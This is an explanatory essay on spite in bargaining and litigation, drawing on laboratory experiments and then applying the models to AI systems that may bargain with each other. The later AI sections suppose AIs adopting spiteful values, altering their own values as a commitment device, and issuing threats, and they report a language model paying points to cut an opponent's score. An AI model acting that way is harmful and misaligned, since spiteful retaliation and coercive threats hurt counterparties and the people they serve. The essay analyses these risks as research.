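The altruists' weight comes from a different experiment, the centipede game, in which two players take turns taking most of a growing pot or passing. At the last move, a player could keep $3.20 and leave the other $0.80, or pass and end up with $1.60 while the other got $6.40. Passing gives up $1.60 to give the other player $5.60, which is worthwhile only for someone who values the other's dollar at 29 cents or more. Of the players who got that far, 18% passed. Levine then used the full set of estimates to predict the earlier moves. Players' choices cost them an average of 1.5 cents per game compared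 with the best choices in his model, versus 14.5 cents if he assumed everyone was selfish.

Levine chose these values from the middle of a range that fits the ultimatum data, so they are rough. The spiteful group's weight, for instance, could be from about 0.73 to 1.

### Which thresholds ordinary spite reaches

How much room two people have to settle depends on their effective weights towards each other. Someone from the spiteful group has a weight of (0.9 + 0.45 × 0.22)/1.45 = 0.69 towards someone from the middle group, who has a weight of 0.43 in return. The table repeats this calculation for every kind of pair, assuming that both people know what the other is like. The last column gives the width of the bargaining range as a percentage of C, the range's width without spite.

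| Pair | Proportion of random pairs | Effective weights | αβ | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both spiteful | 4% | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | 5% |
| Spiteful and middle | 21% | 0.69 and 0.43 | 0.30 | 29% |
| Spiteful and altruist | 11% | 0.53 and 0.08 | 0.04 | 58% |
| Both middle | 27% | 0.22 and 0.22 | 0.05 | 64% |
| Middle and altruist | 29% | 0.06 and −0.13 | −0.01 | 109% |
| Both altruists | 8% | −0.29 and −0.29 | 0.08 | 182% |

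No pair reaches αβ = 1, so every pair could agree on how to share a freely divisible prize. But if a deal needs a range at least 0.1 wide, the pairs in the top two rows fall short in the base example, where their ranges are 0.016 and 0.087. Ordinary spite could then prevent a settlement in about a quarter of random pairs.

Levine's model keeps every weight below 1, which rules out αβ = 1 in advance. But the raw data give some independent support for that limit. Anyone with an effective weight above 1 would refuse an even split, and nobody refused any of the 37 demands for about half. With so few cases, up to about 8% of people could still have such a weight. The proposers had also just made a fair offer, so the result is weak evidence of how people would treat an enemy.

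Threats require much less spite. Towards a stranger of average character, the effective weight is 0.69 for the spiteful group, 0.22 for the middle group and −0.13 for the altruists. We can compare these with the thresholds from earlier examples:

| Action | Weight needed | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Burn a barn worth 10 at a cost of 0.1 | 0.01 | Spiteful and middle groups |
| Do a harm of 10 at a cost of 2 | 0.2 | Spiteful group and, barely, the middle group |
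| Go to trial for 20 when it costs the plaintiff 30 and the defendant 20 | 0.25 | Spiteful group |
| Fight in the base example instead of accepting a share of 0.6 | 0.5 | Spiteful group |
| Go to trial with a baseless claim at the same legal costs | 1.5 | Nobody |
| Smash a new car to damage an old one | 5 | Nobody |

By these estimates, about seven in ten people would carry out a threat that cost them very little, and one in five would carry out a moderately expensive one, so many threats from strangers are worth taking seriously.

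It is harder to say how far the estimates apply outside the laboratory. Levine calls the sums trivial, and someone who gives up $3 to punish a greedy stranger may not give up $300,000 to punish a greedy business partner. But the players were anonymous and had no shared history, and feelings may be much stronger between neighbours or states in a long dispute.

People may also refuse offers for reasons other than spite. Someone who refuses $3 out of $10 may think the offer unfair, or may want to punish that particular proposer while wishing other people well. Levine's model includes some of this reciprocity. Envy can also lead to the same refusals. Someone who dislikes each dollar of being behind as much as losing 75 cents would be indifferent between accepting and refusing $3, just like someone with a spite weight of 0.43. To distinguish envy from spite, an experimenter has to test whether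 people still reduce the other player's money when they are not behind.

### Plaintiffs who go to trial with losing cases

In *Litigation with negative expected value suits*, Deck, Pecorino and Solomon (2024) studied the threat to go to trial at an expected loss, which a selfish person would never carry out. In their laboratory game, a plaintiff who knows the value of the case makes a demand, and the defendant accepts or refuses. They compared behaviour with and without the possibility that a trial would cost the plaintiff more than it was expected to bring in. A selfish plaintiff with such a case should drop it after a refusal, but plaintiffs with such cases dropped them only three quarters of the time.

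If a quarter of these plaintiffs go to trial, refusing their demand costs the defendant 10 on average, because a trial costs the defendant 40 in the earlier example. A selfish defendant should therefore pay up to 10 to settle. This may help explain why refusals rose less than predicted when Deck and colleagues added losing cases. In theory, defendants should have become much more willing to refuse demands that revealed the strength of a case. The overall rate of disputes did not rise.

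Guha and Lavie read these trials as a sign of malice. The proportion of plaintiffs who went to trial is close to Levine's estimate that a fifth of people are spiteful, but the match could easily be a coincidence, because how spiteful a plaintiff must be to go to trial depends on the costs in each game. Guha and Lavie also suggest that hidden malice could explain why defendants in bargaining experiments refuse more offers, and plaintiffs make more generous ones, than theory predicts.

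Inexperience is a plausible alternative explanation. Pecorino and Van Boening (2018) compared two litigation games, one in which the better-informed side made the final offer and one in which the other side did. Behaviour that theory could not explain was more common when the informed side made the offer, as the plaintiff does in the game with losing cases, but it became rarer in later rounds. Practice should reduce mistakes, but there is no obvious reason it would reduce a stable dislike of other people's gains. A plaintiff might also go to trial out of anger at the refusal, which would be triggered spite.

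An experimenter could separate malice from error by raising the defendant's costs and leaving everything else the same. The higher those costs, the less malice a plaintiff needs to go to trial, because the plaintiff can do more damage for the same loss. More of the malicious plaintiffs should therefore go to trial, while those who have only misjudged their own payoff should behave as before.

### Spite in a simulated lawsuit

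Mill and Stäbler tested their litigation model on 1,635 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They ran the experiment in two waves, in 2017 and 2021. Stäbler later analyzed the same data in *Destructive Behavior in Competitive Settings* (2024).

Participants first decided how much to spend on a contest for 10 tokens. They made this choice for five strengths of case, with q between 0.1 and 0.9, both when each side paid its own costs and when the loser paid both sides' costs. They then stated how much of the 10 tokens they wanted in a settlement. If two opponents' requests added up to 10 or less, they settled; otherwise, their spending determined the outcome. Participants did not learn an opponent's choices until the next day, and the instructions did not mention courts or lawsuits. Because everyone chose their spending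 before the settlement stage, the results include people who would have settled.

Mill and Stäbler then measured spite in two ways. First, participants made three choices about money in which they could reduce their opponent's payoff. In two of the choices, they could take away 15 points each time without losing any themselves. In the other, they could give up 20 points to take away 30. The spite score is the fraction of these 60 points that a participant took away. Second, participants rated 17 statements from 1 to 5, including one about taking a punch if someone they disliked would get two. That trade corresponds to a spite weight of 0.5 if punches are the unit. The two measures had a correlation of 0.52.

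The score from the money choices does not estimate α, because people with different weights can get the same score. People with weights of 0.1 and 0.4 would both make the free reductions and refuse the expensive one, so both would score 0.5. Anyone with a weight above about 0.73 would score 1. The score also mixes spite with envy, because the participant starts with less than the opponent in two of the three choices. Only the choice in which both can have 100 points shows whether someone wants to hurt an opponent who is not ahead.

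The next table divides participants at the median score. All amounts are average numbers of tokens.

| Decision | Less spiteful half | More spiteful half |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, each side pays its own costs | 4.24 | 5.55 |
| Spending, loser pays | 5.50 | 5.80 |
| Request in the weakest case, each side pays its own costs | 3.46 | 4.93 |
| Request in the strongest case, each side pays its own costs | 5.90 | 6.22 |
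| Request in the weakest case, loser pays | 3.41 | 4.89 |
| Request in the strongest case, loser pays | 6.24 | 6.28 |

Across both cost rules, participants with a spite score one standard deviation higher spent 0.65 tokens more on average and asked for 0.68 tokens more to settle. The corresponding figures for the questionnaire were 0.71 and 0.83. The spite score accounts for 9% of the variation in spending and 12% of the variation in settlement requests, so most of the variation in both had other sources.

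As predicted, spiteful participants spent more under both rules, and when the loser paid, they spent more only in weaker cases. But the model predicts the same average increase under both rules, and the increase was much larger when each side paid its own costs. The model also greatly underestimates spending. When each side pays its own costs, it predicts average spending across the five cases of 1.7 tokens without spite and 3.4 when both sides have a spite weight of 1, but even the less spiteful half spent 4.24. Mill and Stäbler suggest that people may spend more than predicted because they enjoy winning or expect to regret a loss they could have prevented.

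When each side paid its own costs, spending also did not fall in strong cases. When the loser paid, plaintiffs with the weakest cases should have spent nothing, but they spent an average of 4.09 tokens. The results therefore did not support the idea that making losers pay discourages weak claims.

### Why spiteful people asked for more

Mill and Stäbler predicted that spite would reduce requests in weak cases when each side paid its own costs. In the weakest case, their formula gives a request of 1 token without spite and none when spite has a weight of 0.5. But the more spiteful half of participants asked for 1.47 tokens more than the less spiteful half. When the loser paid the costs, spite should have made no difference, but the gap in the weakest case was just as large.

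The prediction still fails when the formula is corrected to include spite in the value of a settlement. Under the first rule, equal spite on both sides would then leave the request at 1 token, but participants' requests rose. The more likely error is the assumption that both sides are equally spiteful and know it, since participants faced strangers whose spite they could not see. A person's own spite raises the least they will accept by C·α/(1 + α), whatever the strength of the case. The bargaining model therefore predicts that spiteful people will ask an unknown opponent for more when only one side's spite changes.

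This does not explain why the increase was largest in weak cases. When each side paid its own costs, the two sides together spent an average of 9.4 to 10.3 tokens, whatever the strength of the case, so the increase should have been about the same for weak and strong cases. Stäbler suggests that people think too little about what would happen in court and too much about what they concede in the settlement. A spiteful person with a weak case has to concede more, and so has more to resent.

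Careless answers may also have contributed. People who click at random will often appear spiteful on both measures, and their requests will depend less on the strength of the case, as the more spiteful half's did. But random answers would have pulled that half's requests in strong cases down towards 5, and those requests were higher than the other half's. The results were also similar in the second wave, when participants had to answer questions about the rules correctly before continuing.

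Higher requests do not show that spite had closed the bargaining range. In evenly matched cases where each side paid its own costs, people from the more spiteful half spent an average of 5.7 tokens each, so a trial between two of them would leave each with an expected loss of 0.7. Even if both had a spite weight of 0.5, they could settle on any division that gave each at least 3.1 tokens. Their requests averaged 5.54, and each would rather have conceded that much than go to trial. But the two requests add up to more than the 10 tokens available, so the pair would go to court. Two people from the less spiteful half, who requested an average of 4.59 each, would settle.

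The two demands conflict, as in Schelling's example of crossed letters. The experiment could not test whether settlement becomes impossible at αβ = 1, because it did not measure α and gave each pair only one chance to agree. Other experiments show that talks often fail even when a deal is available. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, reports that in 46% of the experimental cases that went to court, both sides had received offers better than the outcome they could expect there.

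Spite also left participants poorer. When each side paid its own costs, the more spiteful half could expect 1.62 tokens against a random opponent and the less spiteful half 2.69. Two participants from the more spiteful half could expect 1.14 tokens each, and two from the less spiteful half 3.13. An even settlement would have given everyone 5. In the bargaining model, a spiteful player gets better terms from an opponent who knows about the spite, but participants in the experiment had no way to know how spiteful their opponents were.

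These results don't prove that spite caused the higher spending and requests. Mill and Stäbler tried to remove social motives by matching some participants with a computer, but this didn't work, they think because the manipulation was too weak. They also measured spite after the contest and towards the same opponent, so competing may itself have made people more spiteful. Stäbler cites an experiment in which Eisenkopf and colleagues tried to provoke bad feeling by letting players steal from each other before a lawsuit, but found no effect on legal spending. The cleanest test would change how spiteful people are without changing their other preferences or beliefs, but Mill and Stäbler know of no way to do that.

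## Applying the analysis to AI systems

These models were built to describe states, firms and litigants. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk apply them to advanced AI systems that may one day bargain with each other. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists possible stakes, including computing power, legal settlements and the values of a successor that two AIs train together.

### Why mild spite could matter

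Clifton treats spite as one of several conflict-prone preferences, which shrink the set of outcomes that agents prefer to conflict. Others are a taste for risk and unforgivingness, where an agent that doesn't get its preferred settlement would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept a different one. Macé and colleagues add excessive concern for honour or status. Like mild spite, mild forms of these preferences can make other causes of conflict worse.

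A disagreement about strength is one such cause. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that people and AI systems could easily misjudge who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and such a war would have no precedent. Suppose in the base example A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. Without spite, A wants at least 0.6 and B will concede up to 0.7, so they can still settle. If both have a spite weight of 0.5, A wants at least 0.7 and B will concede only 0.6, so they fight. The same spite without the disagreement would also have left room for a settlement.

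Spite doesn't worsen every case of private information, however, since a selfish A that knows B's spite weight simply lowers its demand.

Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because an agent will generally try to keep its goals, even as its beliefs and tactics change. If developers failed to give an AI the goals they intended but kept it from becoming spiteful, they might therefore reduce the risk of destructive conflict indefinitely. Macé and colleagues are not confident that this is possible. If an AI's final goals grow out of motives it picked up early in training, developers would have to predict how those motives develop. If the course of training has little effect on the final goals, developers would have to rely on the AI adopting roughly the goal that training rewards.

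One way training could produce spite is by rewarding agents for beating each other. Suppose that each of n agents receives its own payoff minus the group's average. Its own payoff then counts for 1 − 1/n and each other agent's for −1/n, which gives a spite weight towards each of the others of

(1/n)/(1 − 1/n) = 1/(n − 1)

With two agents, both spite weights are 1, so αβ is 1 and no settlement makes both better off than fighting. With eleven agents, the weights are 0.1, and any two of them keep 82% of the bargaining range. An agent rewarded for relative performance may not adopt that reward as its goal, but Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on absolute performance to avoid the risk. An AI could also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate at a loss to themselves, so they suggest filtering the examples it learns from.

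### Inspection, commitment and destructive power

AI systems may be able to show each other what they want. Clifton suggests that an AI could make copies of itself for a counterpart to inspect. This would help when a selfish A can't tell which opponents are spiteful. In the earlier example, A fought the fifth of Bs that were spiteful. Inspection would let A identify those Bs and ask them for less, which would avoid the fights.

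A spiteful B would usually welcome inspection, because A asks for less once it knows B is spiteful. A selfish B would rather hide its motives, but if every spiteful B discloses, refusing shows that B is selfish. Clifton notes that disclosure doesn't always spread like this. Inspection might also expose a military secret, or a system might be so complex that the only way to learn when it would fight is to run simulations that take a lot of computing power.

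Inspection could also give agents a reason to become spiteful. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda counts a change to an agent's own values as a form of commitment. An AI that can make such a change and prove it has the same incentive to become spiteful as a selfish owner has to choose a spiteful negotiator. If two AIs both become spiteful before seeing what the other has done, the product of their weights could exceed 1. Inspection would then only confirm that there is no settlement both would accept.

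Strong commitment ability makes spite less important for threats. A selfish AI that can hand the decision to a subagent with binding, auditable instructions needs no spite to make a threat credible. Instructions of this kind can also make a spiteful AI's promise of restraint believable.

Being better able to make commitments doesn't always make AI systems safer. Clifton warns that making threats modestly more credible could embolden agents to make more of them, some of which they would have to carry out. Two AIs could also clash if, as in an example from the agenda, each locks a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Spite makes such clashes harder to avoid because it leaves fewer pairs of compatible demands.

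AI systems might also be able to destroy far more than the prize is worth. One-sided spite can then rule out every division of the prize, which leads to a fight unless B has something else to offer. The table uses the earlier formula to calculate the threshold at which this happens, with p = 0.6.

| A's conflict cost | B's conflict cost | Spite weight above which A refuses the whole prize |
|---|---|---|
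| 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.17 |

As the damage grows, the threshold approaches c_A/c_B. Destructive power is therefore most dangerous when an AI loses little by using it, for example because its opponent can't reach its backups. A spite weight of 0.11 is about half Levine's estimate for the middle group of people.

### Safe Pareto improvements

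A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, no matter how they would have bargained without it. For example, two AIs could agree to make the same demands as before but, if talks fail, to simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting a real one. The Center on Long-Term Risk favours such arrangements partly because the two sides don't have to agree on what division is fair. It warns in its agenda that early AIs, or the people overseeing them, might make hasty commitments that rule these arrangements out.

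A spiteful agent may refuse to replace a real war with a simulated one, because the simulation spares its opponent the cost of conflict too. Agent A values the simulated war the same as a settlement at x = p, so in the base example it prefers the real war once its spite weight is above 0.5. An ordinary settlement could compensate A for sparing B by giving A a larger share, but a simulated war can't do this unless its terms change.

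Surrogate goals are meant to make threats harmless. B builds a successor that cares about some extra outcome slightly more than about B's original goals. In Clifton's example, the successor treats a threat to simulate clouds the same way as a threat to something its overseer values. A can then demand as much as before by threatening to simulate clouds. If B's successor refuses, A runs the simulation, which harms nothing that B originally cared about.

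For a selfish A, the substitute only has to be slightly cheaper to carry out than the real threat. A spiteful A also gives up the satisfaction of harming B. Carrying out the real threat changes its utility by αh − k, while carrying out a substitute that costs s changes it by −s. A is willing to switch only if

s ≤ k − αh

With h = 10 and k = 2:

| A's spite weight | Most the substitute can cost A | Real cost divided by substitute's cost |
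|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | No limit |

The agenda already lets the target respond as strongly to a substitute threat as to a real threat that takes more resources to carry out. This compensates the threatener for the risk that the target won't respond as promised. The agenda doesn't cover threateners that want the harm for its own sake, but a substitute that takes even fewer resources would work for a mildly spiteful one, provided the target knows α.

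The discount stops working at α = k/h, the same point at which spite alone makes the threat credible. A discounted substitute can therefore deflect threats that A would carry out only because of a commitment, but not threats that A would want to carry out anyway.

B could still offer a higher payment. Suppose α is 0.5, the substitute reduces A's payoff by the same 2, and there is a one in ten chance that B's successor will refuse. By switching, A loses 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 in expected utility. An extra expected payment of 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 compensates A, while B avoids an expected harm of 1. Both can gain, but they now have to negotiate the extra amount, and avoiding such negotiation was one of the scheme's main attractions.

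Whether simulating clouds satisfies A depends on whose losses A enjoys. The successor really does dislike the simulated clouds, so an A that wants to frustrate whichever system it is facing may find this substitute just as satisfying. If A hates the people who built that system, it gets no satisfaction from simulating clouds.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds a scheme that brings in an outside bettor. The players first agree to settle their dispute through a symbolic version of the original game. They then take the actions with the largest total payoff, whatever the symbolic result, and make payments that leave each player with what that result would have given them in the original game. Anything left over goes to the holder of a security that the players sell beforehand. Each player gets the original payoff plus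 a share of the sale price.

A game of Chicken illustrates this. If both players dare, each gets −9. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The security pays 24 if both choose the symbol for daring, because a total of −18 is 24 less than the best possible total of 6. Selfish players who randomise in equilibrium each dare with probability 1/6, so both dare with probability 1/36 and the security is worth 24/36, about 0.67.

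If both players now have a spite weight of 0.5, daring against an opponent who dares is worth −4.5 and swerving is worth −1.5. Against an opponent who swerves, the values are 4.5 and 1.5. The players are indifferent when each dares half the time. The security is now worth 24/4 = 6, nine times as much as before, because spite makes the game more destructive here and avoiding the destruction is therefore worth more. The scheme raises the players' combined resources from an average of zero to 6.

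Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, if a bettor will pay for any security with a positive expected value, this kind of improvement exists essentially whenever the total payoff is not the same in every outcome. Their theorem applies to utilities, so it can include spite. Dividing U_A by 1 + α and U_B by 1 + β puts both on a scale where a payment from one side to the other lowers one utility by as much as it raises the other. The sum of the two is then

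(1 − αβ)(m_A + m_B)/((1 + α)(1 + β))

When αβ is below 1, anything that increases the players' total resources also increases this sum, so both can still gain despite their mutual spite. When αβ equals 1, the sum is zero in every outcome and the theorem's exception applies. The players must also divide the sale price so that each gains. A needs at least α/(1 + α) of it, so an equal split would make A worse off if α is above 1.

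The scheme assumes that players can pay each other and the bettor without limit or loss, which is a strong assumption when a war could destroy most of what both sides own. It also assumes that the players feel no spite towards the bettor, who may end up with a large sum at their expense.

### Whether a less spiteful AI gets worse terms

One objection that Macé and colleagues raise to their own proposal is that competitors may offer worse deals to an AI aligned with human values if they see that it has become less spiteful. The results for known spite support this. In the base example, reducing A's spite weight from 0.5 to 0 lowers its share at the midpoint from 0.70 to 0.65. But B gains what A loses, so the change destroys nothing.

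Macé and colleagues reply that others will tend to under-react to a change in an AI's spite, because they may not know what determines its preferences or may have committed themselves to a policy before the change. The example with hidden spite supports this for a single AI. Suppose that a fifth of Bs are spiteful and A demands 0.8 from all of them. A spiteful B fights and gets 0.2 on average. If its developers had quietly made it selfish, it would have accepted the demand and avoided the fight. B would still have got 0.2, and A would have got 0.8 instead of 0.5.

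The reply is weaker if developers change many AIs and everyone knows it. Suppose that three fifths of Bs are spiteful, so A demands 0.65 and never fights. If developers reduce the proportion to two fifths, A does better by demanding 0.8, which the remaining spiteful Bs refuse. The chance of a fight rises from zero to 40%, and every B ends up with 0.2 instead of 0.35. Further reductions would make fights rarer, but a well-publicised effort that stopped at two fifths would have done more harm than good. The change would probably be less abrupt if spite weights varied more.

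Inspection also weakens the reply, since other agents can react to whatever they can see. But when they can see everything, moderate spite doesn't cause fights, so the remaining question is how the two sides divide the gains from peace. Macé and colleagues' second reply is that reducing spite is most likely to make a difference when alignment has failed. In that case, people have less reason to want the AI that gets worse terms to succeed. They conclude that reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

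### Do language models behave spitefully?

Measuring a language model's spite weight would show which of these thresholds the model could reach. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a related quantity, Fehr and Schmidt's envy weight, in the ultimatum game. A model proposes or responds to divisions of a pot between 2 and 10, with each case repeated 100 times, and the estimate is based on the smallest offer it accepts. For comparison, the paper gives typical human envy weights of 0.6 to 1.0, which correspond to spite weights of 0.38 to 0.5 when a player is behind. The method can't show whether a model would give up some of its own payoff to hurt a counterpart that already had less.

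Many models seem to reject offers less often than people do. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), all the models tested except DeepSeek would accept lower offers than human players would, and GPT accepted as little as $1 in all 100 runs. With a pot of $10, accepting $1 implies a spite weight of at most 1/9 (about 0.11), and a larger pot would lower that limit. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which compares results from several kinds of game, also reports that models are fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game-theoretic prediction than people. But a model that accepts $1 may be repeating the textbook answer, and could behave differently in a dispute it didn't recognise as a standard game.

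*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated the preferences of three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, from their choices in three games about shared resources. Each game had 500 scenarios, and the models knew the rules their partners followed. The estimates allowed for short-sighted planning and random errors, so that these would not be mistaken for preferences. Without special instructions, the models gave almost no weight to the partner's payoff or to inequality.

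These estimates don't rule out spite, because the method restricts the direct weight on the partner's payoff to values between 0 and 1. A spiteful model would get an estimate of 0, the same as an indifferent one. The inequality term could capture some of the spite, but it has the same sign whether the model is ahead or behind. Spite favors a smaller gap when the model is behind and a larger one when it is ahead, so the two effects could cancel.

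In standard tests of social preferences, the same three models valued their own and their partner's payoffs about equally, but these results did not reliably predict how they played the games. A questionnaire would therefore be a poor substitute for inspecting an AI's preferences. When Abels and colleagues told models to care only about widening the payoff gap, the average estimated weight on inequality in the games was −0.988, close to the intended −1. An operator may thus be able to produce something like spite with a prompt, whatever the model does by default.

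A negative weight on a partner can have causes other than spite. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, gave 800 agents based on Llama-3.3-70B different attitudes to risk and had them forage in pairs. Each chose a location, and both ended up at the midpoint, where they shared any reward or loss equally. The agents put an average weight of 0.21 on the location they expected their partner to prefer, compared with 0.34 for people. The weight was negative for 24.6% of agents and 17.7% of people. Because both partners always received the same payoff, an agent could not come out ahead of its partner. A negative weight here means that an agent moved its choice away from its partner's preferred location, perhaps to keep the pair close to its own.

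Some observed behaviour looks more like spite. In one exchange from *neuralFOMO* (2025), which tests eight models for envy, Qwen-3-30B began cooperatively but, after an aggressive move, gave up four points to reduce its opponent's score. This resembles triggered spite. However, other models in the same tests, such as Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, cooperated throughout.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents could pay to punish others after seeing what each had contributed to a common pool. Some agents punished the most generous contributors more, as some people do. People may do this to retaliate, but the agents' punishments barely correlated with those they had received in the previous round. The pattern also reversed between models of different sizes and changed with the wording of the task, so no single spite weight would describe it.

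A better test would let a model give up a known amount to harm another player, with no later rounds. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) includes a suitable choice. A model gives 50 points to a partner who gives nothing back, and can then give up 6 points to take 30 away from that partner. This is worthwhile for a model with a spite weight of 0.2 or more, the same threshold as for giving up 2 to inflict a harm of 10. But the model has been wronged and is far behind, so it might also act out of envy or a wish to punish. An experimenter could separate these motives by varying the amount the model must give up and offering the same choice to models that are ahead and have not been wronged.
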